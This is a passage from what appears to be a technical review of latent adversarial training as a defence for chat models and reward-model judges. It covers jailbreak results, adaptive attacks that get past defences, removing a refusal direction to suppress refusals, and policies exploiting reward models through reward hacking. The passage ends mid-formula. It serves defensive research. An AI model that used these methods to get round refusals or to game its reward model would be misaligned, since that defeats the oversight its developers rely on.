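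| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

The target-free method had the lowest average harm score on all three models and the lowest over-refusal of the five methods on Qwen and Llama. It lowered scores on a set of reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness tests by 2.6 points on Qwen and 0.8 on each of the other two models. The four earlier methods lowered them by between 0.8 and 5.4 points.

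CodeChameleon accounts for much of the difference. On Qwen, targeted LAT cut the GCG score by 86%, from 49.9 to 6.9, but cut the CodeChameleon score by only 15%, from 23.3 to 19.9. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT also scored between 18.9 and 20.2 on CodeChameleon, while the target-free method scored 6.3. The pattern was similar on Llama and Mistral.

All four earlier methods did reasonably well on the multilingual attack, which put familiar requests in unfamiliar languages, but they mostly failed when the request took the form of code. Chen and colleagues attribute their own method's success to perturbations that lead the model to answer in code during training, although they did not design the adversary to find them.

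Over-refusal matters for judges because they constantly have to make fine distinctions of the kind that OR-Bench tests. Targeted LAT made Llama refuse 38% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. Sheshadri's LAT-trained version of the same model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but those requests resembled harmful ones only in style and were probably much easier. Chen and colleagues used other OR-Bench prompts in training, so over-refusal could be higher on prompts from a different source.

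Chen and colleagues ran an additional experiment on Qwen to find out whether variety was responsible for the improvement. They compared four ways of training:

- ordinary refusal training with no perturbation
- targeted LAT with one direction
- their method with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions
- their method with all 512 directions

Training with no perturbation fitted the refusal data fastest but gave the least robust model. Targeted LAT was better, and the two versions with many directions were better still. The 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, so the researchers conclude that the variety of directions matters more than their number.

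The experiment shows that the remaining 448 directions added little, but it doesn't test 64 similar directions or 64 chosen at random. So the improvement over targeted LAT could come from using 64 directions instead of one, from their variety, or from the different objective used to find them.

### Training on simulated jailbreaks

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, their earlier paper from May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the small separate network they had trained on simulated jailbreaks to steer activations back towards refusal. They first showed why training on known attacks isn't enough. For this they used AlphaSteer, an existing method that learns from real jailbreaks how to adjust a model's activations. Training AlphaSteer on GCG alone reduced Mistral's GCG score from 63.3 to 8.8, but the average on five other attacks was still 32.3.

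Adding AutoDAN to the training data cut the AutoDAN score from 35.8 to 1.9 but left the PAIR score almost unchanged, at 37.5. Adding GPTFuzz as well left PAIR at 35.7. PAIR fell to 7.8 only when the training data covered all six attacks. PAIR scored 62.9 with no defence, so training on other attacks transferred to it somewhat, but training mainly lowered the scores of the attacks it included.

The new method used no examples of jailbreaks and averaged 5.3 on the same six attacks against Mistral. AlphaSteer averaged 5.9 after training on all six. The other results were similar:

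| Model | Harm: original | Harm: targeted LAT | Harm: simulated jailbreaks | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: targeted LAT | Over-refusal: simulated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.4% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 23.3% |

General ability fell slightly. On grade-school mathematics problems, for instance, Llama's accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 77.0% and Qwen's from 89.9% to 85.9%.

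The researchers then checked whether the simulated activations resembled those of real jailbreaks. For each kind of attack, they found the ten directions along which the real activations varied most. They measured what fraction of a simulated activation's squared length lay along those directions, and averaged this over the 20 highest-scoring simulated activations. The fraction rose during training for every attack, and harm scores fell as it rose. With an adversary that aimed at a fixed opening phrase, the fraction levelled off early for most attacks.

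This is the most direct evidence that a latent adversary can reach states like those that unseen attacks cause, but it does not establish the coverage the theory requires. The fraction ignores length and sign, so the activations (1, 0) and (−10, 0) get the same score although they are far apart. An adversary could therefore score well without coming within ε of any real attack. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy, not proof of causation.

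The results for targeted LAT also differ between the group's two papers. On the five attacks that both papers used, targeted LAT averaged 5.4 on Qwen in the earlier paper and 9.0 in the later one. The target-free method averaged 3.7 on the same attacks, so its lead is either 1.7 or 5.3 points. Over-refusal for targeted LAT on Mistral was 32.3% in one paper and 4.7% in the other. Both Casper's and Sheshadri's groups found LAT sensitive to its settings, which might explain these differences. Rankings that depend on a few points may reflect tuning as much as the methods themselves.

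### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these results is that tests with standard attacks overstate robustness, because someone who knows how a defence works can look for inputs that get around it. Attackers have broken related defences that work on a model's internal representations, even though these had done well in standard tests.

Chen and colleagues tested this objection on the simulated-jailbreak method, using GCG against Mistral. In the standard test, the attack scored 63.34 on the undefended model and 7.10 on the defended one. The score rose to 12.55 when GCG optimised its string while the defence was running. It rose to 15.54 when the attacker could also read the small steering network and searched for inputs on which the steering would be weakest.

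The standard test therefore understated this attack's harm score by more than half. The defence still removed about three-quarters of the original score, but this result covers only one model and one attack, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

The target-free results are consistent with the objection. On Qwen and Mistral, the method's highest remaining harm scores were against TAP, at 11.6 and 11.2 respectively. TAP revises its prompts based on the defended model's answers, so it adapts to that model without information about how the defence works. TAP is only one attack, though, and it may be strong for other reasons.

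Adaptive tests matter even more for judges, because a policy trained against a defended judge adapts to it by default. A test on a fixed set of known exploits would be more like the test that produced the 7.10 figure than the one that produced 15.54.

### From withheld attacks to unknown ones

Tests with withheld attacks can show that robustness transfers to known kinds of attack outside the training data. The evidence for such transfer is fairly strong. LAT reduced the success of PAIR, GCG and many-shot attacks without training on any of them, and the target-free method did the same for requests disguised as code.

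The evidence is weaker when the test attacks are also used to choose settings. Casper and colleagues used attacked data to choose a layer. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu and colleagues tuned their methods on small subsets of HarmBench, a standard source of harmful requests and attacks. A stricter design would fix every setting before running the withheld attacks.

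Transfer to known attacks is also an uncertain guide to unknown ones. If a model completely resisted seven kinds of attack, and future kinds came from the same distribution, Hubinger's formula from the theory section would give a 1 in 9 chance of failure on the next kind and a 7 in 15 chance of at least one failure among the next seven. These figures are optimistic because the known kinds are the ones researchers have thought of and found easy enough to build, not a random sample.

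Results can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. In the May 2026 paper, targeted LAT averaged 5.8 on Qwen over six attacks. The later paper added CodeChameleon, an attack that had been public since 2024, and targeted LAT scored 19.9 on it.

Trojans come closer to undiscovered failures, because a trojan is a specific fault that the clean training data never trigger. But researchers plant trojans, usually with a distinctive trigger and a narrow effect. A judge's preference for long answers, by contrast, comes from ordinary training data and affects its scores on almost every response. LAT could remove a memorised keyword and still leave that preference intact. Researchers also have to think of a trojan before planting it, just as they have to think of an attack before withholding it, so neither kind of experiment can measure how well LAT covers kinds of exploit that nobody has thought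 of.

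## Studies of activations: where refusal and reward hacking are represented

Training against an inner adversary can remove a failure only if perturbations within the adversary's bound can reach the activations that represent the failure. Studies of activations therefore give some indication of whether the refusal results will transfer to judges. If a single direction in activation space controls a behaviour, an adversary that finds it can simulate many attacks on that behaviour, but a failure that takes many forms, each with its own direction, requires the adversary to find them all.

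Suppose ten exploits each shift a judge's activations by a distance of 1, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. An adversary that always perturbs the activations in the same direction can reproduce at most one of these shifts. If it splits a perturbation of length 1 equally among all ten directions, it moves the activations only 1/√10, or about 0.32, along each.

### One direction for refusal

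In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Adding this direction made one model refuse a harmless request to list the benefits of yoga.

The researchers also did a preliminary study of jailbreaks that append an optimised string to a request, and found that these strings suppressed the same direction. An adversary that suppresses it during training may therefore put the model in a state similar to one that a real attack causes. This could be why training without the direction protects chat models fairly well.

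The direction does not account for all refusals. When the researchers removed it from Llama-2 7B, 22.6% of harmful requests succeeded with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% succeeded without it. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, where 79.2% succeeded with it and 74.8% without it.

### How LAT changes the refusal direction

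In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how LAT affects the refusal direction, which they expected the perturbations to disperse. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They used Casper's code for both kinds of training.

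They found each model's refusal direction with the method Arditi's group had used, taking last-token activations at layer 14 of 32 for 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They also paired the instructions, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these differences varied most.

They then removed each model's direction from its activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. Finally, they repeated the test with directions taken from a different model. The first two result columns show how much of the variation the top two directions explained, and the last three show refusal rates.

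| Version of Llama-2-7B-chat | First direction | Second direction | Refusals without its own direction | Refusals without the original model's direction | Refusals without the LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The top two directions explain about 74% of the variation in the LAT model and 54% in the original, so Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal. But most of the increase comes from the second direction, whose share roughly quadrupled. Refusal in the LAT model may be easier to describe with two directions than with one. Some of the variation may also be unrelated to refusal, since the harmful and harmless instructions covered different topics. One harmful instruction asked for a script to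 exploit software, while a harmless one asked for health tips.

The LAT model refused slightly less often than the original after each had its own refusal direction removed, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7–20.1% for the LAT model and 16.9–23.9% for the original). The model trained with embedding perturbations did clearly better than both.

With the same direction removed from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained model was within the margin of error. Removing the LAT model's direction also reduced the other two models' refusals the most, cutting the original model's from 20.4% to 10.8%. So LAT seems to have made the model slightly harder to attack with a given direction, while making an effective direction easier to measure. LAT would do little or nothing to hinder an attacker who measured the direction again after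 training.

This result comes from one small model and one kind of attack. The attacker needs access to the activations, whereas a policy can influence a judge only through text. Still, the result is a reason to measure a judge's weaknesses again after LAT instead of testing only the directions found beforehand.

### Directions for reward hacking

The closest equivalent for reward models is *HARVE*, in which researchers measured directions for several kinds of exploit in eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They began by assembling 1,203 pairs of responses. Each pair contains a good answer and a "hacked" answer with a deliberate or naturally occurring flaw. The flaws follow 13 patterns in five categories:

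- **Surface mimicry:** made-up sources, legal jargon, and citations that don't support the point.
- **Broken reasoning:** a missing part of a legal test, or a reversed burden of proof.
- **Sycophancy:** reasoning that favours the user's preferred outcome, disclaimers in place of an answer, or the removal of appropriate caveats.
- **Off-topic answers:** a good answer to a similar prompt or to an altered instruction.
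- **Style over substance:** confident errors, subtle errors, and distracting answers designed by hand.

The first three categories contain 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and law students reviewed the results. In one pair, a tenant with a broken heating system asks how to fight an eviction. The hacked answer gives similar advice but adds fabricated or unsupported legal authority. The hacked answers in these categories are on average only about 1% longer than the good ones, so length explains little of the difference in scores. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a benchmark of general-purpose questions.

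Before any changes, the reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Their accuracy also varied with the type of hack. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose correctly every time when the hacked answer reversed the burden of proof, but only 21.4% of the time when the hacked answer removed caveats.

### Editing the reward head

For each reward model, the researchers chose the three or four legal patterns on which it did worst in the training data. They kept only the pairs in which the hacked answer had scored higher, subtracted the good answer's last-layer activations from the hacked answer's, and averaged the differences for each pattern to get one direction. Each direction was based on about nine pairs on average, and a few on only three.

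Together, a model's directions span a subspace, which contains every combination of them. If w is the reward head's weight vector and P is the projection onto this subspace, the edited head is

w_new = w − αPw.

With α = 1, the edit removes the component of w that lies in the subspace. For example, let w = (1, 2, 3), and suppose two exploits shift the activations along (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). These directions span the plane of the first two axes, so the edited head is (0, 0, 3), and neither shift affects the score.

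The researchers chose values of α between 1.10 and 2.50, which reverse the component instead of only removing it. With α = 1.25, the head in the example becomes (−0.25, −0.5, 3) and penalises shifts that it used to reward. The head therefore succeeds on these patterns partly because it has learned to score them down, which requires knowing what the patterns look like.

The edit changes no other weights. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the hacked pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. In all eight models, fine-tuning helped less than the edit on the chosen patterns.

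### Patterns withheld from the edit

The researchers built every subspace without using the two general-purpose categories (off-topic answers and style over substance). These five patterns are the study's closest stand-in for undiscovered exploits. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer before and after the edit. The last column gives results for the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a separate benchmark that tests subtle differences between responses.

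| Reward model | Patterns used for the edit | Off-topic answers (withheld) | Style over substance (withheld) | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 53.2% → 85.5% | 52.2% → 69.0% | 75.7% → 75.7% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 58.9% → 78.9% | 52.2% → 55.3% | 79.3% → 79.8% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 46.5% → 82.9% | 88.9% → 90.3% | 79.8% → 77.2% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
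| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 75.1% → 92.4% | 81.4% → 82.7% | 83.9% → 83.4% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 67.9% → 90.3% | 47.4% → 65.5% | 71.5% → 73.6% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 57.5% → 87.0% | 53.5% → 62.4% | 75.7% → 76.7% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.9% → 84.4% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 84.5% → 79.8% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 73.2% → 88.4% | 66.8% → 63.7% | 88.1% → 83.4% | 62.7% → 63.8% |
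| Average change, in points | +24.0 | +5.7 | −1.1 | +5.3 |

The edit worked well on the patterns it targeted, but little of the benefit carried over to the 419 withheld pairs. The average gain on those pairs was about 2.6 points, roughly a tenth of the gain on the targeted patterns. Most of that gain came from two models that had done no better than chance on off-topic answers. The edit made judgments of style over substance slightly worse on average.

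In their summary, the researchers write that performance on patterns outside the edit improved in all eight models, but their results by model show declines of 0.4 to 1.9 points in three of them. The summary also gives average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns and 2.4 on RM-Bench, both smaller than the averages calculated from the results by model.

The RM-Bench gains are also weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. The researchers considered RM-Bench performance when choosing α, and RM-Mistral's gain of 20.7 points accounts for about half of the total across models. They didn't train a policy against any of the edited models, so it isn't known whether a policy would move to patterns outside the subspace.

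### How many directions?

The researchers conclude that reward hacking occupies a multidimensional subspace. The method can't establish this by itself, because it produces one direction per targeted pattern, so four patterns give up to four directions even if one would have been enough. The limited transfer to withheld patterns is better evidence. If all 13 patterns had shifted the activations along the same direction, removing that direction should have helped much more with the withheld patterns.

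The researchers also split each direction into a part along a general style direction, which they estimated by comparing long good answers with short ones, and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered performance on the targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They interpret this as a sign that reward hacking arises from several directions interacting.

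A simpler explanation is that the effects of the two parts may just add up. Suppose style adds 1 to a hacked answer's lead over the good one and the remainder adds another 1, while the hacked answer's lower quality subtracts 0.5, so it leads by 1.5. Removing either part leaves it ahead by 0.5, and the ranking is still wrong. Removing both puts it 0.5 behind. The combined edit can therefore correct many more rankings than the two separate edits.

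The measurements also suggest that a last-layer adversary would end up far from these exploits. At the last layer, the adversary always pushes along w. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.24 with w, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If an exploit shifts the activations by 1 at this angle, the adversary can raise the score just as much by moving 0.24 along w, which leaves it about 0.97 away from the exploit's activations. An adversary at an earlier layer might get closer, but the researchers measured only the last layer.

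### The size of the activations

An exploit can also depend on how large the activations are. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation to differences in the length (norm) of the last-layer activations. A reward model's score is w·h, where w is the model's output weights and h is these activations, so doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles the score.

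The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this growth in activation norms. A pair with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31. Doubling both responses' activations raises the margin to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, even though the judge is no better at ranking them. Training can therefore make the norms vary widely, and an unfamiliar response's norm may then raise or lower its score regardless of its quality. A model can also weaken an inner adversary with a fixed ε by scaling up its activations.

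Hong and colleagues propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), which penalises the model when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. For example, if one pair scores 12 and 10 and another scores 1 and −1, the total is 22. Lowering both scores in the first pair by 11 brings the total to zero without changing either pair's margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. Scores of 100 and −100 also add up to zero, so BSR doesn't directly prevent extreme scores, but the researchers found that it reduced the spread of norms. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes BSR as suppressing extreme rewards in general, and contrasts it with a method that reweights individual pairs.

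To test BSR, Hong and colleagues treated another reward model's preferences as the true ones, as Gao and colleagues had done. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely. For one ordinary reward model, τ was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. New response styles therefore reduced agreement even without a policy searching for exploits. Reward models trained with BSR agreed best with the true preferences in all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses.

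Two other variants help test the explanation. A loss that should spread the norms further gave worse results than the ordinary loss. But removing the norm from the score also gave worse results, so the norm must carry some useful information. These results support limiting the norm's spread, but they are weaker support for the researchers' claim that this spread is the main source of over-optimisation, because BSR may help in other ways.

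The activations of unfamiliar responses also spread in new directions. In an 8-billion-parameter reward model with ordinary training, the effective rank of the activations was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. With BSR, it was 33.5 and 33.6. A latent adversary limited to directions that are common in the training data could therefore miss part of the space that new responses occupy. Ordinary LAT has no such limit, but nothing in particular directs its search there either.

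On RM-Bench, BSR at its strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of how well a policy performs.

The unregularised model in this comparison was Skywork-Llama-3.1, one of the eight that *HARVE* edited. The edit raised its accuracy on hard pairs by 6.5 points, compared with 7.9 for retraining with BSR. The comparison is rough because the two studies report different starting accuracies for the model. Still, the gains were similar in size even though the edit changed particular directions and BSR changed scale.

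Hong and colleagues also trained policies against both versions of the judge. The policy trained against the ordinary reward model wrote responses averaging 2,180 in length, and the one trained against the BSR version averaged 1,337. Their length-corrected win rates were 8.4% and 9.0%. So BSR made responses much shorter and slightly better, without any examples of padded answers labelled as exploits.

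### Other judges and the policy

There is less evidence for generative judges. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that when short strings flipped a judge's verdict from "no" to "yes", the changes in its final activations were concentrated in a few directions and pointed against its "no" direction. They present this as a description of successful attacks, not as their cause.

Some of the information useful for identifying exploits may lie outside the judge, in the policy's activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to these activations as well as the text. It shows theoretically that this lowers an upper bound on the reward model's error if the two models' activations are sufficiently aligned, though the error itself may not fall. If the policy's activations do help identify exploits, an adversary that perturbs only a judge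 that reads only the text has no access to that information.

### What the comparison implies for LAT

These studies suggest that refusal depends heavily on one direction, while different kinds of reward hacking depend on different directions. If that is right, an adversary that removes or perturbs a single direction should transfer poorly from chat models to judges. An adversary that searches for many different directions, such as the nuclear-norm method of Chen and colleagues, should do better. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a judge with either kind of adversary.

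The contrast between refusal and reward hacking may also be less sharp than it looks. Arditi's group removed a direction from every layer of a chat model and observed its behaviour, whereas *HARVE* edited only the final scoring step. Reward hacking also covers many errors, while refusal is one behaviour. It might be fairer to compare refusal with a single pattern of reward hacking, such as the removal of caveats, which could also have one main direction.

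Increasing the norm of a response's activations moves them in a direction that depends on the response, so a small fixed set of directions won't contain all such changes. Allowing more varied directions would help an adversary reach them, but it would also give the adversary more ways to turn a bad response's activations into those of a good one, which is the main danger of LAT for a judge.

All the directions in these studies come from exploits that researchers already knew about. *HARVE* withheld some patterns when making its edit, but the researchers already knew those patterns too, and the edit's benefit on them was small. A more direct test would run an inner adversary on a reward model and measure how closely the adversary's perturbations match the activation shifts that withheld exploits cause. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for jailbreaks, but none of these studies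 made it for a judge.

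## Experiments on reward models, under attack and under policy training

The most direct evidence on latent adversarial training (LAT) for judges comes from Tamber and colleagues. They trained reward models while perturbing the token embeddings, which is the shallowest form of LAT, then attacked the models with edited text and trained policies against some of them. Their method builds on earlier work such as FreeLB (2019) and ALUM (2020), which perturbed the embeddings of language-understanding models and could improve both accuracy and robustness.

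### Attacks on models trained with embedding perturbations

Tamber and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They replaced its output layer with one that produces a score and trained the model on two public preference datasets. The inner adversary took a single gradient step each time.

For comparison, other reward models were trained on altered text. One was trained on simple edits, such as deleting a word or swapping two characters. Another was trained on token swaps from HotFlip, which uses gradients to find replacements that raise the score. A third was trained on responses with an unrelated sentence inserted, and a fourth on all three kinds of altered text plus embedding perturbations.

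The tests used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that sets one good response against three worse ones. The researchers first discarded prompts that any of their models got wrong. An automated search then edited each of the 300 worse responses until it outscored the good one or had received 512 edits. At each step, the search scored 256 candidates made with simple edits, HotFlip token swaps, or word swaps that a separate language model proposed to fit the context.

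In a fourth test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good response. The attack succeeded if the score rose at all.

The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 edits.

| Reward model trained with | Simple edits | Token swaps | Word swaps | Inserted sentences | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
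| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% | 62.9% |

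Training with embedding perturbations reduced the success rate of each editing attack by less than five percentage points. The attacks still fooled the judge nearly every time, but they needed more edits. Part of that increase comes from counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Among successful attacks alone, the average still rose from about 68 to 103 edits for simple edits, from 73 to 92 for token swaps and from 45 to 57 for word swaps.

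Stronger perturbations didn't help much. Tamber and colleagues tried three values of ε, the largest 16 times the smallest. As ε increased, the success rate of simple edits showed no clear trend (84.3%, 89.0%, then 85.7%), and that of token swaps fell slightly, from 94.0% to 91.3%.

Inserted sentences raised the score 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of the time, so two of the three models did worse than the model with no adversarial training. The rates are low and come from only 100 different responses, so the differences are uncertain. Still, increasing ε showed no sign of helping. One possible reason is that perturbations at fixed token positions may not imitate the effect of added text.

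The researchers may have used too small an ε. Of the three values they tried, they chose the middle one because it gave the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, and they required the other two to give a lower loss than ordinary training. This ruled out any ε that made the judge more robust but less accurate.

However, token-swap training had to meet the same requirement, and its strongest version did far better. It cut the success rate of token swaps to 42.0% and that of simple edits to 30.3%, although its training included no simple edits. A swap replaces one token's embedding with another's, which probably changes the embedding much more than the embedding adversary could with ε at most about 0.0005.

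None of the models, including the combined one, trained on word swaps. Word swaps succeeded against the combined model 97.0% of the time, though they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. The combined model's robustness was therefore mostly limited to the kinds of attack it had trained on.

The high success rates partly reflect the size of the search. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a query. A search that could make up to 128 simple edits succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9% against an adversarially trained one. With up to 512 edits, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78%. Policy training is also a long search against one judge, so a test that allows few edits could greatly overstate how well protected the judge would be during training.

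More preference data may also improve robustness. The researchers attacked Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they knew, without adversarial training. Simple edits fooled the 3-billion-parameter version 57.3% of the time, token swaps 68.3% and word swaps 89.7%. These rates are close to the combined model's or lower. But the 8-billion-parameter version was easier to fool, with rates of 84.0%, 88.0% and 93.7%, so neither more data nor a larger model reliably fixes the problem.

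All of these tests perturbed embeddings or text, not deeper layers. Perturbing deeper layers might work better, but the closest evidence for this is weak. In Casper's DeBERTa text classifier, perturbing a deeper layer improved results by only about 1% over perturbing the embeddings.

### Training policies against the combined model

Tamber and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training makes a reward model harder for a policy to exploit. They trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three reward models of the same size: one without adversarial training and two combined models, at medium and high strength. They used two values of the KL coefficient β.

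Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, then compared the finished policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that came first. The table compares each policy with one trained against the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | β | Preferred | Tied | Ordinary model's policy preferred | Average lead (scale of −2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
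| Combined, medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 0.07 |
| Combined, medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | 0.10 |
| Combined, high | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | 0.07 |
| Combined, high | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | 0.10 |

All four leads are statistically significant but small. By comparison, training against the ordinary reward model gave the policy a lead of 0.29 over the untrained chat model at β = 0.01, and 0.21 at β = 0.02.

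Policies trained against the combined models also tended to drift less from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. The high-strength model produced the least drift. Less drift could improve a policy by keeping it near responses that the judge scores accurately. The combined models' policies did better with less drift, but tightening the KL penalty alone, by raising β, reduced the ordinary policy's lead over the untrained model.

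The improvement doesn't seem to come only from better accuracy on ordinary responses either. The medium-strength model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on benchmarks (67.8% against 66.9%). The high-strength model scored 67.1% and had a marginally worse loss on held-out pairs, yet its policies did about as well as the medium-strength model's.

These results don't show how much embedding perturbations contributed, because Tamber and colleagues didn't train a policy against a reward model that used only those perturbations. In the attack tests, altered text helped more than embedding perturbations did, so it may also account for most of the benefit here. But a policy doesn't have to edit a bad response one token at a time, so resistance to such edits may not predict resistance under policy training well.

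The experiment may also have stopped before serious over-optimisation began, since even the policy trained against the ordinary reward model was still better than the untrained one, as judged by Gemini. A longer run could show whether the combined model delays a decline in quality or only gives a small improvement early on.

### Training on exploits that a policy finds

Adv-RM, the method from *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searches for actual examples of exploits, so it lacks LAT's main attraction, which is avoiding that search. It trains an adversarial policy to write responses that a target reward model R₁ scores high and a second reward model R₂ scores low.

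If R₁ scores a response above the average for the starting model's responses to that prompt, the adversarial policy earns

R₁ − λR₂.

Otherwise the policy earns a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. Suppose λ = 10 and R₁ scores a response at 2. The policy earns 2 + 10 = 12 if R₂ scores the response at −1, but 2 − 20 = −18 if R₂ also scores it at 2. The search therefore finds responses on which the two models disagree and misses exploits that fool both. In one set of experiments, R₁ and R₂ differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many biases.

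The researchers kept only the responses with unusually large disagreement. They paired each with an ordinary response to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary one as better and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. The attack stopped working after two rounds.

That result shows that the reward model resists the attacker that supplied its training examples. The researchers did not withhold any kind of exploit, so the result doesn't show whether the model would resist a different attacker.

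The Adv-RM attack worked on large, leading reward models. Four people compared 50 pairs of responses for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. By their judgment, Adv-RM succeeded in 100% of cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

Each model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger Nemotron overrated responses without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the reward models, so an exploit found on one may help little in training another.

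The researchers also used two language models to evaluate the attacks. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, the success rate was 71% according to DeepSeek-R1, 24% according to Llama 405B, and 83% according to the human judges. The researchers suggest that adversarial responses may fool language models as well. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use a language model to measure true quality, including Tamber's policy comparison.

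In policy training, Adv-RM mainly delayed the decline in quality. Policies trained with it improved for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary reward models, as measured with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. In a separate experiment, where the same Nemotron model served as a gold reward model, Adv-RM raised the best score only slightly but greatly reduced the later fall.

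Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse. The researchers suspect that the examples were too similar and that the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds also tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### Detecting exploits from a judge's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector on its activations. A policy called the Hacker tries to get high scores from the reward model while avoiding detection. The detector, called the Auditor, is a small neural network that reads the last vector the reward model computes before the score and estimates the probability that the response is genuinely good.

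The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The good examples are preferred responses from the original data. For the bad ones, the researchers can't simply use every high-scoring Hacker response, because some may deserve their scores. They rank the responses by

S = (1 − C) · G.

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, relative to the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine between two activation shifts, one from the rejected response to the Hacker's response and the other from the rejected response to the preferred response.

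Suppose the preferred response lies in the direction (1, 0) from the rejected one and outscores it by 2. The Hacker's response lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and outscores the preferred response by 3. Then C = 0.6, G = 3/2 = 1.5 and S = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If the Hacker's response lay in the direction (1, 0) instead, C would be 1 and S would be zero, however high its score. The method therefore has trouble with exploits that look like exaggerated versions of good responses, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

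During policy training, the Auditor's estimate A scales the reward:

R · A^γ.

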